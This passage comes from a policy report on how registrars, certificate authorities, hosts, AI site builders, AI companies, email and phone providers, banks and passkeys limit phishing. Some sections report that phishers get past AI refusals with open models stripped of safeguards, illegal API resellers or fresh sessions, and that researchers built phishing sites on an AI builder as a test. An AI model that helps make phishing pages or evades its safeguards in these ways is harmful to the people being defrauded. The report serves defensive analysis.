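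The rules also apply to one name at a time, so if someone reports one of a phisher's 50 domains, the registrar has to deal with that one but has no duty to check the other 49. Interisle's case studies suggest that registrars often don't check. In one set of 442 names used to phish people on Telegram, registrars had suspended only 34 after several months. In three domain endings where Interisle could count removals, registrars had removed between 7% and 16% of the blocklisted names and none of the thousands of related names that blocklists had missed.

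A working group of the GNSO, the part of ICANN that makes policy for generic domain endings, has proposed closing this gap with *associated domain checks*. Under the draft recommendations in the GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026), a registrar with actionable evidence against one domain would have to investigate whether related domains were also being used for abuse. It could identify them through the customer's account, similar names, shared servers or other information it already holds. Hacked domains would not trigger a check.

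The checks would probably find many related domains. CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations* reports that ICANN's researchers, using only public data, found associated domains for 56.4% of the malicious names they studied. Registrars would also have payment and account records. At the average price of a phishing domain, a phisher who lost 50 names at once would pay about $235 to replace them, compared with less than $5 for one.

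Still, the draft requires a registrar to check only its own customers. FUNNULL spread its purchases over several registrars and domain endings, so each registrar would see only some of its names. Governments that advise ICANN want registrars to share information with each other, which would help with such buyers.

The policy is a long way from taking effect. The GNSO published its draft on 18 August 2026 and took comments for 40 days. According to CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*, the working group planned to start reviewing the comments at ICANN's October meeting in Bali. The group must then write a final report for the GNSO's council, and ICANN's board must approve the result before registrars have to comply.

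A second process, on limiting API access, has not begun. *INFERMAL* linked API access to a larger increase in abuse than any other feature in the table above. ICANN (2025) reported general support for working on both topics, and the GNSO Council chose to start with associated domain checks.

### Checking buyers before a name works

Registrars already have to check customers' details and confirm an email address or phone number, but their contracts generally give them 15 days after the sale to do so. Phishers can finish long before then. In the Dutch study, the average site went offline within two days of registration.

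Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen* reports that ICANN's government advisers again asked at the Bali meeting for registrars to finish these checks before a new domain starts working. They also want the rules on associated domains to be in force before ICANN adds its next round of domain endings, which Interisle expects from 2027. Their statement contained no formal advice to ICANN's board, so it does not oblige anyone to act. Registrars agreed to keep discussing the 15 days, and the governments suggested continuing until ICANN's next meeting in March.

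An email or phone check would mostly add delay and a little work for each account, since a phisher can easily get a new email address. The stricter identity checks behind the 63% figure would be harder to pass, but they are also the ones registrars resist most.

### The registrars' case

Registrars' objections concern cost, mistakes and privacy, and they are much stronger against some proposals than others.

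EuroDNS, a registrar, says in *ICANN 85 Mumbai* that briefly checking the other domain names in a phisher's account costs very little and that most registrars already do it. It is concerned about the scope of such checks and wants the burden of proof to stay with whoever reports the abuse or with ICANN.

Checking every buyer would cost more. If each check cost $1, an invented figure, checking all 85 million generic names sold in 2025 would cost $85 million, or about $10 for every name that reached a blocklist. Checking each customer once, or only those who buy in volume, would cost far less. CENTR, the association of European country registries, favours checks based on risk. According to Domain Brief's *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber*, CENTR believes that sellers should not treat every customer as a possible criminal, and that smaller registries lack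 automated tools and access to official records. Registrars remain sceptical of checks before a domain goes live and want more evidence from the country endings that use them.

A mistaken suspension can take a business's website and email offline. Checks on associated domains make such mistakes more likely, because innocent people can share a reseller, a server or a privacy service with a phisher. The GNSO draft tells registrars not to assume that domains that share only some features have the same owner. According to CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks*, most commenters supported the checks but wanted safeguards against acting on weak evidence that domains are connected.

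Domain owners currently have little protection if a registrar wrongly suspends their domain, because ICANN's contracts do not require any way to appeal. CENTR wants owners to be able to object when no public authority was involved in the decision, while registrars and registries see no need to require this. CircleID's *Looking Ahead* argues that ICANN should create a standard process for challenging suspensions. This seems a reasonable exchange for faster suspensions, since an appeal need not delay them.

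Associated domain checks raise a smaller privacy problem than identity checks on all buyers. Under the draft, registrars could use only information they can already access in the normal course of business, and should use the minimum they need. The working group rated the privacy risk as low in its own assessment. Identity checks on all buyers would require registrars to collect documents from millions of people with no connection to phishing, and criminals could steal those documents.

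### Why certificates are a weak barrier

Ninety-nine percent of the Dutch phishing sites had *domain-validated* certificates. To issue one, the certificate authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain, not who the applicant is or what is on the site.

A certificate authority may not check who controls a domain each time it issues a certificate. Until recently, it could reuse an earlier check for up to 398 days. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) found certificates for domains that no longer existed, and three issuers confirmed that the rules allowed this.

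Certificate authorities give three reasons for not policing content. A certificate makes a connection private and confirms which domain is at the other end, and they say it was never meant to show that a site is legitimate. They see a domain once, often before there is anything on it, whereas browser makers and blocklist operators can look at the page itself. Refusing certificates to suspicious sites would also let the authorities decide what can appear on the web, since a site without a certificate is barely usable.

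Critics, some of whom sell certificates with stricter checks, reply that many people have learned to take an encrypted connection as a sign that a site is safe. They add that a certificate authority is one of the few organisations to see a phishing domain before it has any victims, and could at least refuse names that obviously imitate a bank. Google partly addressed the first point in 2023, when it removed the padlock symbol from Chrome's address bar because people misunderstood it.

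The Dutch study gives some idea of how well certificate authorities could stop phishing by refusing suspicious names. Bijmans and colleagues scored the names in new certificates for signs of phishing, such as a bank's name or words related to payment. Their program flagged 7,936 addresses, and they could confirm phishing on 1,443 of them, or 18%. Some of the others may have been phishing sites built with kits the team did not know, but an authority that refused every flagged name would have turned away many harmless sites. Refusing only names that mention a bank would have missed more than half of the confirmed phishing sites, since 770 of the 1,363 in the final data mentioned none. These results strengthen the authorities' argument, at least when they have only a name to go on.

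### What the public logs reveal

Certificates are more useful to defenders as an early warning, through the transparency logs, than as something issuers can refuse. A defender can check a false alarm by visiting one page, whereas wrongly refusing a certificate leaves a legitimate owner without a working site.

Bijmans and colleagues checked how much time this saved by comparing the phishing sites they had found with APWG's database. Only 77 sites appeared in both, and their system had found 76 of those first, by a median of 11.3 hours. The other 1,286 were missing from APWG's data.

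*Sunrise to Sunset* measured a gap of nearly nine hours between a page's first victim and its listing. If the 11-hour lead applied to those pages, defenders would know about a typical one before anyone fell for it. The comparison is rough, because the lead comes from 77 Dutch bank pages and the gap from a year of attacks on one payment company, but it suggests that the logs could shorten the period when phishing does most of its damage.

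Sommese and colleagues tested the logs on a much larger scale, comparing them with the daily lists of active names that registries share through ICANN, from November 2023 to January 2024. The logs showed 42% of new domains before the daily lists did, and half of those within 45 minutes of registration. The Dutch phishing sites took an average of three hours to come online, so a defender could often have had a couple of hours to prepare.

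The other 58% of new domains did not get a certificate straight away, so they could not be spotted early in the logs. The logs are also of little use against phishing on hacked sites, which usually have certificates already, or on free subdomains when the host covers all its customers with one certificate.

About 1% of the new domains in the logs never appeared in the daily lists, because they were added and removed between two lists. More than half of these short-lived names were gone within six hours. Sommese and colleagues think fraud or abuse is the most likely reason for their early removal. They also had complete records for one European country's domain ending, where the public data included only about a third of such names.

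Registries could close most of this gap by sharing changes as they happen. The registry for .com offered such a service about 15 years before the study but dropped it because people could misuse it. Spammers, for example, could use a live list of new website owners. Sommese and colleagues propose giving access only to subscribers whom the registry has vetted, such as security researchers. This would put no new burden on domain buyers, and it would help defenders against phishing pages made with either kits or agents, because it relies on the domain name rather than the page's code.

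### What shorter certificates change

The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on their rules, voted in 2025 to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates in stages. It fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

Shorter certificate lifetimes will do very little to stop phishing directly. Most phishing pages are gone within hours or days, so even a 47-day certificate will outlast them. Let's Encrypt, the main issuer in the Dutch study, already limits its ordinary certificates to 90 days, so the Forum's limits won't affect those until 2029.

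The Forum is also reducing how long an authority can reuse a check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10 by 2029. Authorities will therefore issue fewer certificates for domains that sellers have already deleted or suspended, which should remove some false leads from the logs.

Shorter certificate lifetimes will also make the logs much longer. A site that renews every 47 days needs about eight times as many certificates as one that renews every 398 days, and almost all of the extra entries will be routine renewals for legitimate sites. Defenders looking for new phishing sites will have to filter out these renewals. This is easy if they keep a record of the names they have already seen.

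## What can hosting companies, site builders and AI companies still control?

A phisher who uses a free subdomain never buys a domain name, so controls on domain sales don't apply. Only the hosting company can remove the page without taking its other customers offline. AI site builders often give out free subdomains, so the same company may both write the phishing page and host it.

### What phishers borrow from a free host

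A phishing page on a free subdomain benefits from the hosting company's reputation. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh, 2022) studied phishing pages made with 17 free website builders, mostly drag-and-drop tools that predate AI site builders. The median page was on a domain 13.7 years old, compared with 71 days for phishing sites on other domains, so filters that distrust new domains had little evidence against these pages. Strutt and Piscitello add that companies tend to trust any link under a well-known hosting domain. A company that blocked the whole domain would also block the legitimate sites under it.

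All 17 builders used their own certificates for customers' pages, so a new phishing page added no entry to the certificate transparency logs. *Phishing in the Noise* (Nowak, Mazurczyk and Syta, 2026) describes shared certificates as common practice at free hosts. Public domain records don't help much either, because they often describe the hosting company and not the page's owner (*PhiShark2026*). Usually only the host knows which account published the page.

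Interisle's yearly studies count phishing attacks at *subdomain providers*, companies that give out free or cheap addresses under their own domains. Each study covers the 12 months to April.

| Study | Attacks at subdomain providers | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 300,000 | Over 16% |
| 2024 | Over 450,000 | 24% |
| 2025 | 202,585 | 10% |
| 2026 | 432,990 | 10% |

The 2023 count is an estimate based on the 51% growth that Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024) reports for the following year. The last two rows come from the Cybercrime Information Center.

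The fall in subdomain attacks in the 2025 study came largely from Blogspot, Google's blog-hosting service. One company could make that much difference because phishers use only a few hosts heavily. In the 2023 study, Interisle traced 80% of the subdomain attacks to eight providers. But phishing as a whole did not fall in the 2025 study, because attacks outside subdomain providers rose by about 300,000, more than the roughly 250,000 that disappeared from them. Many phishers may have switched to buying domains.

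Strutt and Piscitello say in the 2026 study that phishers made much heavier use of other providers. The table only weakly supports this. Interisle's count of all attacks also more than doubled, probably in part because its data changed, and the share on subdomains stayed at 10%.

Phishers keep trying new hosts. *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform* (Davison, 2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky found phishers using a web-app platform run by the Chinese company Tencent, after earlier cases on Google services and the app builder Bubble. In December, *Reputation Radar #22* (2026) described phishing pages made with the AI site builder of Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting AI models.

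### Slower blocking and fewer removals

Free hosts have a poor record of removing phishing pages. Between November 2022 and May 2023, Saha Roy and colleagues followed links on Twitter and Facebook to 31,405 phishing pages on 17 site builders and reported them to the companies. They compared the results with those for the same number of phishing pages hosted elsewhere.

| | Free website builders | Other hosting |
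|---|---|---|
| Removed | 29% | 78% |
| Median time to removal | 9 hours 43 minutes | 3 hours 47 minutes |
| Listed by Google Safe Browsing | 18% | 74% |
| Median time to listing | 6 hours 1 minute | 51 minutes |

The exact percentages are doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Google lists 31% of the free-hosted pages and 83% of the others within a day, more than the table gives for a whole week. The program that chose the free-hosted pages may also have flagged some harmless ones, which a host would rightly leave up. But the program that chose the comparison pages was less accurate, so these errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

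Some hosts answered most reports, removed the phishing page and closed the phisher's account, while others never replied. These results are more than three years old, so they are better evidence of how much a host's effort matters than of how any host behaves today.

### Checking accounts and pages

Removing a page from a free subdomain costs phishers almost nothing if they can easily open another account. In 2025, Unit 42 found that a popular AI site builder would publish a site without verifying an email address or phone number. Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain 2025*, sponsored by APWG and two other anti-abuse groups, recommends stronger checks on customers, limits on opening accounts in bulk, and faster handling of reports from trusted sources.

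The cost model gives a rough idea of what account checks could achieve. With the invented numbers used earlier, a phisher with free hosting, cheap messages and an agent-built page spends $42 on a site that reaches ten victims. If the host closed the account after every site and a new account cost $5 in phone numbers and effort, the cost per victim would rise from $4.20 to $4.70, or 12%. Checks could not raise the cost much further, because a phisher who found them too expensive could instead buy a domain, for an average of $4.71, and rent a server. That would at least involve a registrar again.

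Hosts can also scan pages, and a check when a page is created or published would prevent far more harm than a daily scan, if it recognised the page. Lovable told Proofpoint that in July 2025 it began checking for malicious sites as users typed their requests, and scanning published projects once a day. A daily scan reaches a new page 12 hours after publication on average. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, most victims had visited within nine hours of the first victim.

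Phishing pages are probably easiest to recognise when they imitate famous brands. A scanner can compare a new page with Microsoft's login page, but it may have no copy of a regional hospital's staff portal, and a fake portal looks much like one the hospital commissioned. Agents also save phishers the most when they target these lesser-known organisations. Site builders could reduce the problem by asking for proof of ownership whenever a page carries an organisation's name and collects passwords, though this would irritate agencies that build sites for clients.

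A site builder like Lovable receives both the request for a page and the page itself, whereas an AI company may not know where the page ends up and an ordinary host doesn't see the request. Lovable also keeps some control when customers use their own domains, because it still hosts those sites. It could therefore have removed the fake government pages that KELA reported, even though the attackers had bought lookalike domains.

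### Did Lovable's changes work?

In 2025, Proofpoint's researchers made working phishing sites on Lovable with one or two requests, and Lovable did not stop them. Its changes that summer are the best-documented response by any AI site builder. *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* (Andriushchenko, 2025), written for the company in August, reports that Lovable was blocking about 1,000 projects a day for breaking its policies and that staff had removed over 300 sites in two weeks. Lovable also took down a group of hundreds of phishing domains within a week of receiving Proofpoint's findings.

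These figures don't show how many phishing sites got through. The 1,000 projects include every kind of violation, and a phisher who rewords a blocked request several times may account for several of them.

In the one outside check of Lovable's changes, Guardio Labs still created a malicious site without any warning from the platform, SC Media reported. Guardio made one attempt, soon after the changes.

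Guardio then became Lovable's supplier and now scans every site created on the platform, which it says prevents millions of visits to harmful sites. This is probably an improvement, because Guardio's engine examines the new page instead of waiting for its address to gain a bad reputation. But Guardio, which had tested Lovable more publicly than anyone else, now has a commercial interest in the result, and nobody else seems to have published a comparable test since.

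Lovable promises on its *Phishing/Fraud Report* page to act within 24 hours on violations it confirms. PhishDestroy, an anti-phishing project, logged one case in which a Lovable page imitating the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase came down on 15 March 2026, 43 days after the project first reported it. One case is little evidence of Lovable's usual speed, but a page imitating such a well-known brand should have been easy to confirm.

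### Abuse desks and hosts that ignore them

Outside the site builders, reporting a page to its host still gets uneven results. *ReDence* reported all 4,042 of its scam sites to their hosting companies. Of the 71 companies, 27 never replied and 18 only acknowledged the report. The other 26 confirmed that the reports had helped them remove 583 sites, or 14% of the total.

The share of the sites that were offline rose from 17.7% to 41.3%. That is an increase of about 950 sites, well above the 583 confirmed removals. Some hosts may have removed sites without telling anyone, and scammers may have abandoned others.

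Large hosts are automating the review of reported phishing pages. Cloudflare, which hosts websites and carries traffic for many more, describes a system in which software analyses reported pages and passes the inconclusive ones to staff. Such systems could shorten the time between a report and a removal, but not the hours before anyone reports a page.

Some hosts deliberately ignore complaints and advertise that they do. They seem to matter less to phishing than to other crimes, since the Dutch phishers described at the start mostly used ordinary commercial hosts. Interisle's 2025 study found that US-based companies hosted over half of all phishing sites, and that the United States was the top hosting location for the fifth year running. Better abuse handling at ordinary American companies would therefore reach more phishing than action against uncooperative hosts abroad. Text-message scams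 may be an exception, since scammers had registered 65% of the domains in Interisle's toll-scam sample through one Chinese registrar, and a third of those domains used one hosting company in China.

When a host refuses to act, governments can impose sanctions that freeze its assets and bar their companies from doing business with it. Other networks can also refuse to carry its traffic. The best-known example of this is McColo, a Californian host popular with spammers, which its two main connection providers cut off in November 2008. Spam fell by more than half almost immediately, but Google found that it had returned to its old level about four months later.

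Sanctions have run into similar trouble. In July 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza, a Russian host that it accused of serving ransomware gangs. That November it also sanctioned a British company that it described as a front Aeza was using to move its infrastructure. In both cases the activity moved, though neither case shows what happened to phishing customers. A phisher whose site was only meant to last a day loses little when a host disappears, whereas someone running a phishing service has servers and customer records to move.

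### AI companies and the ways around them

AI companies can refuse a request or close the account that made it. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries Anthropic does not serve, so it does not show how many phishers lost access. As with free hosting, how much a ban hinders a phisher depends on how hard it is to open another account.

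Bans are likely to work better against frauds that are evident from the conversations themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one such fraud, in which a network of accounts posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia, using both an automated chatbot and messages that people wrote with ChatGPT. Someone who asks a coding agent for one login page leaves much less evidence, which is also why models refuse such requests so unevenly. An account that produces login pages for a dozen unrelated banks in a week would be easier to spot, and an AI company can look for that pattern without judging any single request.

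Phishers can avoid both refusals and bans by running a downloadable model on their own computers. The model's maker can't see their requests or take the model back, and they can remove its safeguards. Phishers can also buy access from a reseller, who passes customers' requests to a commercial model through accounts in other names. The AI company may then see only the reseller's accounts. Closing them could cut off many criminals at once, but only until the reseller opens more.

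Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attackers using both routes in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning published on 24 November. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agent software designed for testing an organisation's own security, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC attributed the change to speed, persistence and low cost. It found that the tools did not let attackers do anything they couldn't otherwise do, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

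Some attackers use older open models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, quoted in CyberScoop, said that the safeguards on these models are easy to overcome and that an attacker who meets a refusal can often just start a new session. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents.

The warning concerns hacking, but copying a login page is easier than breaking into a network, so models that can do the second should be able to do the first. The uncensored models in *PhishGen* did poorly, but they were small and could not test their own pages. The warning therefore weakens the case for refusals as a defence of unusual targets, where refusals had their largest effect in the cost model. If an open model can copy the hospital portal, the phisher does not have to go back to a programmer at $116 per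 victim.

Agents could also affect which web addresses phishers use, since phishing pages can be hosted on hacked websites. Loui described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an agent, given only rudimentary instructions, found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. If agents make break-ins that easy, phishers could return to hacked sites, and neither registrars nor free hosts would have an account to close. Neither the NCSC nor CrowdStrike reported such a shift. The NCSC says ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, and the same practice would protect small websites from becoming phishing hosts.

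### Agents that buy their own domains

The tests of coding agents described earlier did not show whether an agent could open an account and buy a domain by itself. Several companies now sell this ability to legitimate customers. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 30 April that agents could create an account, start a paid subscription, register a domain and put a site online. It says people can be asked for permission but no longer need to enter card details.

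To use Cloudflare's service for AI agents, the user must already be signed in to the payment company Stripe, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare lets AI agents open accounts, buy domains and ship code* (2026). Stripe then vouches for the user's identity and passes on a payment token, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Agents can now create Cloudflare accounts, buy domains, and deploy* (2026). Cloudflare therefore relies on whatever checks Stripe made when the user signed up there.

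Other sellers draw the line in different places.

| Company | What an agent can do | Check on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, with Stripe | Open an account, pay, register a domain, publish a site | User is signed in to Stripe and can be asked for permission |
| OSIR | Buy a domain; manage servers, email and billing | User logs in and confirms |
| OpusDNS | Change up to 1,000 existing domains at once | User confirms each action on the company's server within about five minutes |
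| GoDaddy | Search for available names | Agent can't buy; user has to go to the website |

OSIR's *Your AI Agent Can Now Buy the Domain Too* (2026) describes a domain purchase that takes about three seconds after the customer approves it. OSIR's assistant tools also cover hosting and email, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so one account could supply much of what a phishing site needs. The details for GoDaddy and OpusDNS come from Domain Brief's *Wenn der KI-Agent Transfersperren setzt*, whose author discloses a small advisory role at OpusDNS.

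Most of these checks protect customers from faulty or manipulated agents. They do little to protect the public from dishonest customers, because a phisher who tells an agent to buy a domain will also confirm the purchase. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* reports that proposals for verifiable agent identities are still competing. An agreed standard would help against phishing only if each agent could be traced to a person whose identity had been checked.

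These services save phishers time more than money, since a domain costs the same whether a person or an agent buys it. The time matters most to phishers who replace many sites a day, but they could already use registrars' APIs, which *INFERMAL* linked to far more abuse. If agent tools attract abuse in the same way, the purchase limits discussed earlier could cover them too, and would hardly affect someone who wants one domain for a side project.

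If many hosts and registrars come to rely on one payment company to vouch for customers, through arrangements like Cloudflare's, that company could connect a phisher's purchases across all of them, which no single registrar can do today. Closing one account would then cut the phisher off from every participating seller. For now the effect is small, because phishers can still use sellers that don't take part.

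## What still limits phishers once a site is running?

Even if an agent can build a page, publish it and buy its domain, the phisher still has to get people to visit and then make money from what they type. Email providers, phone companies, banks and the organisations that run login pages control those steps. Some can stop an attack without finding the fake site.

### Getting an email delivered

Since February 2024, Google has set rules for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, these senders must authenticate their mail, which lets Gmail check that a message comes from the domain it names. They should also keep the share of messages that recipients mark as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, or 15 complaints per 5,000 messages. A domain that crosses the threshold once counts as a bulk sender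 permanently, and Google enforces the rules faster for domains with no history of sending in bulk. In November 2025, Google began rejecting more of the mail that breaks these rules.

These rules cut unauthenticated messages to Gmail users by 65%, with 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to Google figures cited in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells email authentication. An earlier rule requiring some form of authentication on every message had already cut them by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

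Neither figure counts phishing, and a newsletter publisher who corrected a faulty setting would lower both as much as a phisher who gave up. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* comes closest to measuring harm. It says users reported 35% fewer scams reaching their inboxes in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google credits its new security features in general, so the effect of the sender rules alone is unknown.

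Email authentication shows which domain sent a message, much as a certificate shows which domain a browser has reached. It makes a bank's own domain harder to impersonate, but it doesn't show that the sender is honest. Darktrace (2026), a security company, found that 70% of the 32 million phishing emails it detected in 2025 passed DMARC, the standard that checks whether the visible sender matches the authenticated domain. The share for all phishing may be lower, because Darktrace's product often runs alongside other filters that may already have removed messages that fail. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* reports that 46% of 450 million emails failed the same check.

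Some companies also weaken their own protection. Microsoft detected about 129 million malicious messages between July and September 2026 that spoofed the domains of well-known business services. Many reached inboxes despite being detected, because customers had set exceptions that overrode the filter. Tightening those exceptions would be inexpensive, though the filter would also stop some legitimate mail.

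Google's rules don't apply to mail sent to Google Workspace, its service for organisations, so they limit mass phishing of consumers much more than phishing aimed at one hospital's staff. Agents save phishers the most on that kind of targeted attack.

### Text messages, adverts and workplace chat

Phishers have other ways to reach people. According to APWG's report, phishing by voice call grew 20% in the quarter when text-message phishing grew 40%. In the same report, ZeroFox, which monitors social media for its customers, says malicious activity in adverts on Meta's platforms rose 571% from the first quarter to the second.

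The 571% is a growth rate given without a count, so the starting number could have been small. It also covers every kind of threat, and phishing made up only 3.5% of what ZeroFox found on social media, far behind impersonation and other scams. The increase is reasonable evidence that fraudsters are buying more adverts, but weak evidence that phishing sites now depend on them.

To advertise a site, a phisher needs an account and has to pay, and the platform can inspect the advert before anyone sees it. Platforms can therefore block phishers much as registrars can. But a phisher pays for every batch of people reached instead of once per domain, and a cheaper website doesn't reduce that cost.

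Phishing through Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service, is also growing. Microsoft's monthly figures, quoted by KnowBe4, imply that attacks were about 32% more common in June than in March. Email filters do not usually cover chat, so companies have to protect it separately.

Phone companies can block texts in transit or limit how many a customer sends. In July 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, announced rules that will require them to do both. According to Decision Marketing's *New rules to force mobile networks to block scammers*, operators must collect reports of scam texts, links and numbers, block messages that contain them, and set volume limits on pay-as-you-go SIM cards. The companies that carry businesses' bulk texts must check their customers.

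Ofcom's *Combatting mobile messaging scams* estimates that operators already block at least 600 million suspected scam messages a year. That seems to be a projection from one quarter, since Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers* gives an average of about 50 million a month for January to March 2025. Nobody knows how many got through. The consumer organisation Which? (2026) puts reports of suspicious messages at about 100 million in the year to April 2025 and losses at about £65 million a year. It wanted Ofcom to give guidance on acceptable volume limits. ISPreview's *Ofcom Introduce New UK Rules to Tackle Mobile Messaging Scams* (2026) reports that Ofcom has left operators to work out whether the rules cover RCS, the newer replacement for ordinary texts.

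In March 2022, Singapore set up a registry of *sender names*, the words that appear in place of a phone number at the top of a business text. According to the country's regulator, IMDA, scams by text fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, before registration became compulsory.

The registry probably didn't cause the whole drop. IMDA's *Anti Scam Measures* says that texts accounted for 10% of scam reports in 2021 and 8% in the second quarter of 2022. If total reports had stayed level, a 64% fall in text scams would have cut their share from 10% to under 4%. Either other scams also fell steeply, or text scams were unusually high in the last quarter of 2021 and would have dropped somewhat anyway.

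Later Singaporean figures are even harder to attribute to one measure. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 17.9% fewer scam and cybercrime cases in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. By then the government had also disrupted more than 105,000 scam-related phone lines in 2025 and limited each person to ten postpaid SIM cards, according to its digital ministry, MDDI.

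### Between the theft and the fraud

Phishers earn nothing from a stolen password until somebody uses or sells it, which can take days. *Sunrise to Sunset* measured this delay by tracking individual victims from the fake page to their real accounts.

When a phishing page made a victim's browser contact the real company, the browser often sent a session identifier that the company's site had stored in it on an earlier visit. The company matched the identifier to an account, then told Oest and colleagues when a fraudulent transaction had occurred on that account and when its login details had appeared in a public dump of stolen data. The researchers saw only anonymised identifiers, never names or account details.

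Of the visitors the company could identify, 7.42% later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.19 days after visiting the page. The earliest frauds came within an hour, and about 4% came after more than 14 days. Login details for 63.61% of the defrauded customers appeared in a public dump, after an average of 6.92 days. Oest and colleagues infer that criminals tend to use an account first and sell the login afterwards.

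The study reports 7.42% as a lower bound because more than half of the recorded visits came from people who could not be linked to an account. The company was also securing some accounts during the study, which may have lowered the figure. However, a few of the customers counted may have been defrauded for reasons unrelated to the phishing page.

The researchers reported tens of thousands of these visits to the company, which could then flag accounts to prevent break-ins or secure those that criminals had already entered. The company adopted the system permanently, but the paper does not report how much fraud it prevented.

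The visits also showed which customers were most at risk. The average victim loaded 2.43 pages. Customers who loaded more than that and then arrived at the company's real website, presumably because they had finished filling in the forms, were ten times as likely to suffer a fraudulent withdrawal later. A bank could use this to freeze the few riskiest accounts immediately and monitor the rest.

Five days is much longer than the roughly nine hours in which most victims arrive, so a bank can miss the phishing site and still prevent the loss. In the invented cost model, securing half the accounts in time would double a phisher's cost per person robbed, as would finding sites early enough to halve the number of victims.

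But the five-day average comes from one payment company in 2018–19, and criminals may have become faster since then. EvilTokens, for example, cut the time needed to search a stolen inbox from days to minutes. The company's data also leave out phishing pages that never contacted its servers and anything criminals did elsewhere with stolen identity documents.

### Logins that a fake site cannot collect

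A *passkey* replaces the password with a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The website stores one, which is useless to a thief, and the customer's device or password manager keeps the other secret. When the customer signs in, the website sends a random number. The customer unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, the device signs the number with the secret key, and the website checks the signature.

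The browser ties each passkey to the domain where the customer created it. On a lookalike domain it finds no matching passkey and signs nothing, and the customer has no password or code to type in by mistake. Because the browser checks the address and not the page's appearance, passkeys protect equally well against pages made with a phishing kit, by a programmer or by an agent.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use. An earlier count, reported in Mobile ID World's *FIDO Alliance Reports 3 Billion Passkeys in Use*, was just over 3 billion. The alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) surveyed 11,000 adults in ten countries. Of these, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts, and 49% said they used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time. The survey covered only people who regularly log in to online services,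 so the figures for whole populations are probably lower.

Many employers that have begun adopting passkeys still rely mainly on other sign-in methods. Of 1,400 managers at organisations with 500 or more employees, 68% said their organisation had deployed passkeys or was deploying or testing them, but only 30% said employees mostly signed in with them. In 57% of the organisations, the usual method was one that a fake page can capture, such as a password followed by a code. A separate survey described in Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows* found that only 13% of organisations had deployed passkeys at scale.

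A passkey protects an account only if the account has no weaker way to log in. If the website still accepts a password, phishers can ask for it on a fake page. That may be why only 32% of the organisations that had begun introducing passkeys reported fewer phishing incidents.

Account recovery is harder to close off to phishers, because people lose their phones and need to get back in. In the FIDO Alliance survey, 89% of organisations were confident that they could restore access after an employee lost a passkey, but this is little evidence that they would turn away an impostor. Some of their recovery methods, such as having a manager or colleague vouch for the employee, depend on somebody's judgement.

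Passkeys also don't protect a card number typed into a fake parcel page, and they don't stop device-code phishing, where the victim signs in on the genuine site. For cards, the nearest equivalent would be for banks to have customers approve new mobile wallets in the bank's own app instead of texting them a code. A fake page would then have no code to collect, although a customer could still approve the request by mistake.

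### Speed, and who pays

| Control | Does it depend on speed? | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Takedowns and browser warnings | Yes, within hours | Hosts, registrars, browser makers and the imitated brands |
| Rules for bulk email senders | No | Legitimate senders |
| Blocking texts with known bad links | Yes, the operator has to learn of the link first | Phone companies |
| Volume limits and registered sender names | No | Phone companies and businesses that send texts |
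| Securing accounts after a theft | Yes, but often within days | Banks, and customers whose payments they hold up |
| Passkeys | No | Organisations that run logins, and users who lose a device |

A bank that refunds its customers, or an employer whose own systems are at risk, prevents its own losses by introducing passkeys, whereas a registrar that checks who buys its domain names pays to prevent other people's losses. The employer may also save money in other ways, as 35% of the organisations introducing passkeys reported fewer password reset requests.

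Passkeys are especially promising for protecting unusual targets, where agents reduce phishers' costs the most and blocklists are least effective. A hospital could protect its staff's accounts by requiring passkeys for every login, without knowing that a fake page existed.

An organisation may not find this change easy. The most common organisational obstacle in the FIDO Alliance survey was compatibility with older internal systems, cited by 38% of managers, followed by budget approval (35%). Among those who reported technical obstacles, 39% mentioned devices shared by several employees, which many hospital staff use. The survey left out organisations with fewer than 500 employees, so it doesn't show how many small councils, clinics and suppliers could make the change.
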